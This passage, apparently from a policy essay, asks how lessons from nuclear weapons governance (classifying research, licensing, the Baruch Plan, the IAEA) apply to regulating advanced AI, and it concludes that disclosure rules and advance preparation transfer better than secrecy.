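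Legislators could address part of this problem by deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which duty. For example, a law might require a company to get approval before releasing its next model if independent testers had repeatedly got usable help with a biological weapon from an earlier one. Legislators would then settle the rule before they knew which company it would affect. They would still need to revise the law to cover dangers nobody had imagined, but they would not have to restart the whole argument after each worrying test.

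### Classifying AI research

Limits on chips and computing power become less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of both. Mark and Scher therefore examine a scheme modelled on Restricted Data, under which government agencies could classify dangerous AI research, including research by private scientists. They write that if chips are the new fissile material, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science".

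Their best historical evidence comes from before the Manhattan Project. In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. The most important was probably a report on how carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it. If the American result had appeared in a journal, the Germans might have found their mistake.

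This is a good argument for withholding a particular result, but the physicists were lucky that their rivals had made an error. They were also a small community with a common enemy. Researchers in many companies and countries now work on AI, and one of them could publish what the others had agreed to withhold.

#### The legal route

Congress would have to pass a new law to classify AI research in general, but existing law may already cover nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. The government could demand information from the developer or ask a court for an injunction.

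The consequences would depend on how the company released the model. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter the model's answers, and perhaps only the answers would count as secret. If it publishes weights from which anyone can extract the design, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. The government set a precedent in 1976 when it classified a bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had produced from public sources.

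Zhang and Henderson also point out a problem with intent. A developer's public warnings about nuclear risks might help prove that it had "reason to believe" harm would result, which a conviction requires, so a cautious company lawyer could advise against issuing them. Zhang and Henderson recommend clear federal guidance on when a model raises this problem, which would reduce the risk.

#### The First Amendment problem

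American courts presume that a court order forbidding publication, called a prior restraint, violates the constitutional right to free speech. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Judge Warren thought the *Progressive* article met this standard, but everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Officials trying to suppress an AI paper would have no comparable demonstration of the danger, and might have to rely on a forecast that other experts disputed.

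Mark and Scher expect the Constitution to protect academic research most strongly and commercial research perhaps less. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another, but not model weights, which no human can read as an argument. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

Licensing the release of models should be easier to defend than classifying research. Even if a court treated a licence as a restriction on speech, it might accept the licence if the standards were clear, decisions were quick, applicants could go to a judge and the government had to justify any refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in resolving conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could support rules on models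 that help people make biological weapons, but they are less sure that courts would accept the more abstract danger of losing control of an AI system as a justification.

#### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers often need to know how the most capable models work, so a rule that hid dangerous methods from rivals could hide them from these researchers too. Secrecy similarly kept safety information from staff at Oak Ridge, and kept cipher designers from learning of the attack that DES could resist.

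Supporters could answer that the government can give some outside researchers security clearances. This would help, but officials would choose whom to clear, and a cleared researcher who found a flaw might be unable to tell the public. Secrecy also loses value with time. Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, observe that the greatest atomic secret was that a bomb could work at all, and Hiroshima revealed it. Competitors similarly learn from the release of a powerful AI model that one can be built.

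### A short time for radical proposals

In a study excerpted in the same collection, Zaidi and Dafoe examine attempts to govern nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951. They conclude that when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis, governments may seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive. In 1945 people had just lived through a terrible war and expected the next one to destroy whole cities. The United States had unusual influence, governments were setting up the United Nations, and famous scientists were campaigning for international control. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations.

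Support for the idea was "tenuous and fleeting", and secrecy, muddled policymaking and worries about security weakened it. Governments that want to use such a moment therefore need plans ready in advance. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, urges experts to prepare the technical side of verification now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Hatz describes a study by Baker suggesting that inspectors could check an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear treaties if they focused on chips and governments developed the methods early.

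One objection is that the Baruch Plan failed in conditions that favoured it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure to the Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. On this view, international agreement depends more on a shared interest than on a dramatic moment.

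In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich also doubts the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She notes that governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to make nuclear technology more acceptable and to strengthen American leadership. Countries adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

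Although the Baruch Plan failed, the IAEA later adopted one of its aims, which was for inspectors to give early warning if a country diverted nuclear material. The plan's failure also suggests avoiding a treaty that freezes AI development while one country is ahead, because the others would see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

Ord also draws a lesson about timing from the spies in the Manhattan Project. In Hatz's account, Ord argues that leaks would keep rivals so close behind that the leader in AI would have little time to spend on safety. He is replying to people who would leave much of the work on AI safety until just before the most powerful systems arrive, when researchers will know more about them.

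Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to make plutonium before it could test a bomb. An AI competitor that already had enough chips could use a stolen method much sooner, and could run stolen weights almost immediately. The Manhattan Project was a single wartime programme, so it can't show how fast AI secrets will leak, but the comparison gives developers good reason to begin safety work before they need it.

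### How different is AI?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that nuclear history can inspire AI policy but can't be a template for it. Several differences between nuclear technology and AI support this view, though each affects some proposals more than others.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable machine-learning models produced in 2023, 51 by companies and two by governments. Private development is a serious obstacle to a secret state programme or to a treaty under which governments promise to stop work they do not control. It is a weaker objection to licensing, since the United States licensed private utilities to run nuclear reactors.

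*Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Digi24's Romanian account of the essay, emphasises that people can also copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Retraining can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Gibbons compares this with the American military's effort to keep every nuclear weapon "safe, secure, and under positive control". AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. The locks that Kennedy ordered for bombs in Europe worked because the government knew where all the bombs were.

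Chips are the closest match to fissile material, because companies need large numbers of them and few countries can make the best ones. But they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling chips does little once a developer has published a model's weights.

Nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI can be used almost everywhere. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this as a reason to reject policy based on the nuclear model. Klyman and Piliero argue that a country can run power reactors without taking the steps specific to making bombs, but that no similar line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A model that helps chemists find medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent. Röhrlich's history makes this contrast less sharp, because most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement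 about where the line was, and governments had to negotiate it. They may be able to draw lines for AI too, though probably around particular abilities rather than whole systems.

AI has had no shared shock like Hiroshima, so politicians must ask voters to make sacrifices now to prevent a harm that still seems abstract. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can strike back after an attack, more nuclear weapons have little extra value. Nobody can yet see a similar point for AI, so a country that is ahead may have less reason to agree to stop.

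The *Foreign Affairs* essay also questions whether nuclear governance succeeded as well as its admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Israeli air strikes destroyed reactors or other facilities in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo. If pressure, expense and luck explain much of the success, an AI agency modelled on the IAEA might lack the conditions that helped the original.

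### Which lessons survive

The proposal to classify research is the weakest. Secrecy worked best when few people knew the science, and courts could more easily accept it when everyone knew what the weapon did. Neither condition holds for most AI research. A narrower version in which companies protect model weights from theft and withhold specific instructions for nuclear or biological weapons still makes sense. It would leave most scientists free to check one another's work.

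Licensing can still work for the most expensive models, because it needs only an identifiable developer and a point at which an official can still refuse permission. That point matters more because models are easy to copy. But if training a dangerous model becomes cheap, a licensing agency will not find everyone who does it. Governments would then have to rely more on controls at later stages, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and Vermeer's comparison with genetic engineering would fit better than the comparison with nuclear technology. Because AI has so many uses, licensing should also focus on a few catastrophic abilities, or the agency would spend its time on harmless products.

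The case for disclosure depends least on AI being like nuclear technology. Officials need information from private developers either way, and they can use it to decide whether licensing is necessary. The history gives them little reason to assume that stricter rules will follow automatically, so the first law should state what evidence would trigger those rules.

The advice to prepare for a political opening also still holds despite the objections, although an opening may never come. Without waiting for a treaty or a disaster, governments can develop ways to inspect chips, and legislators can draft emergency procedures. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic work could also make a treaty more credible, because a government that cannot inspect its own companies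 can give a rival little proof of what they are doing.
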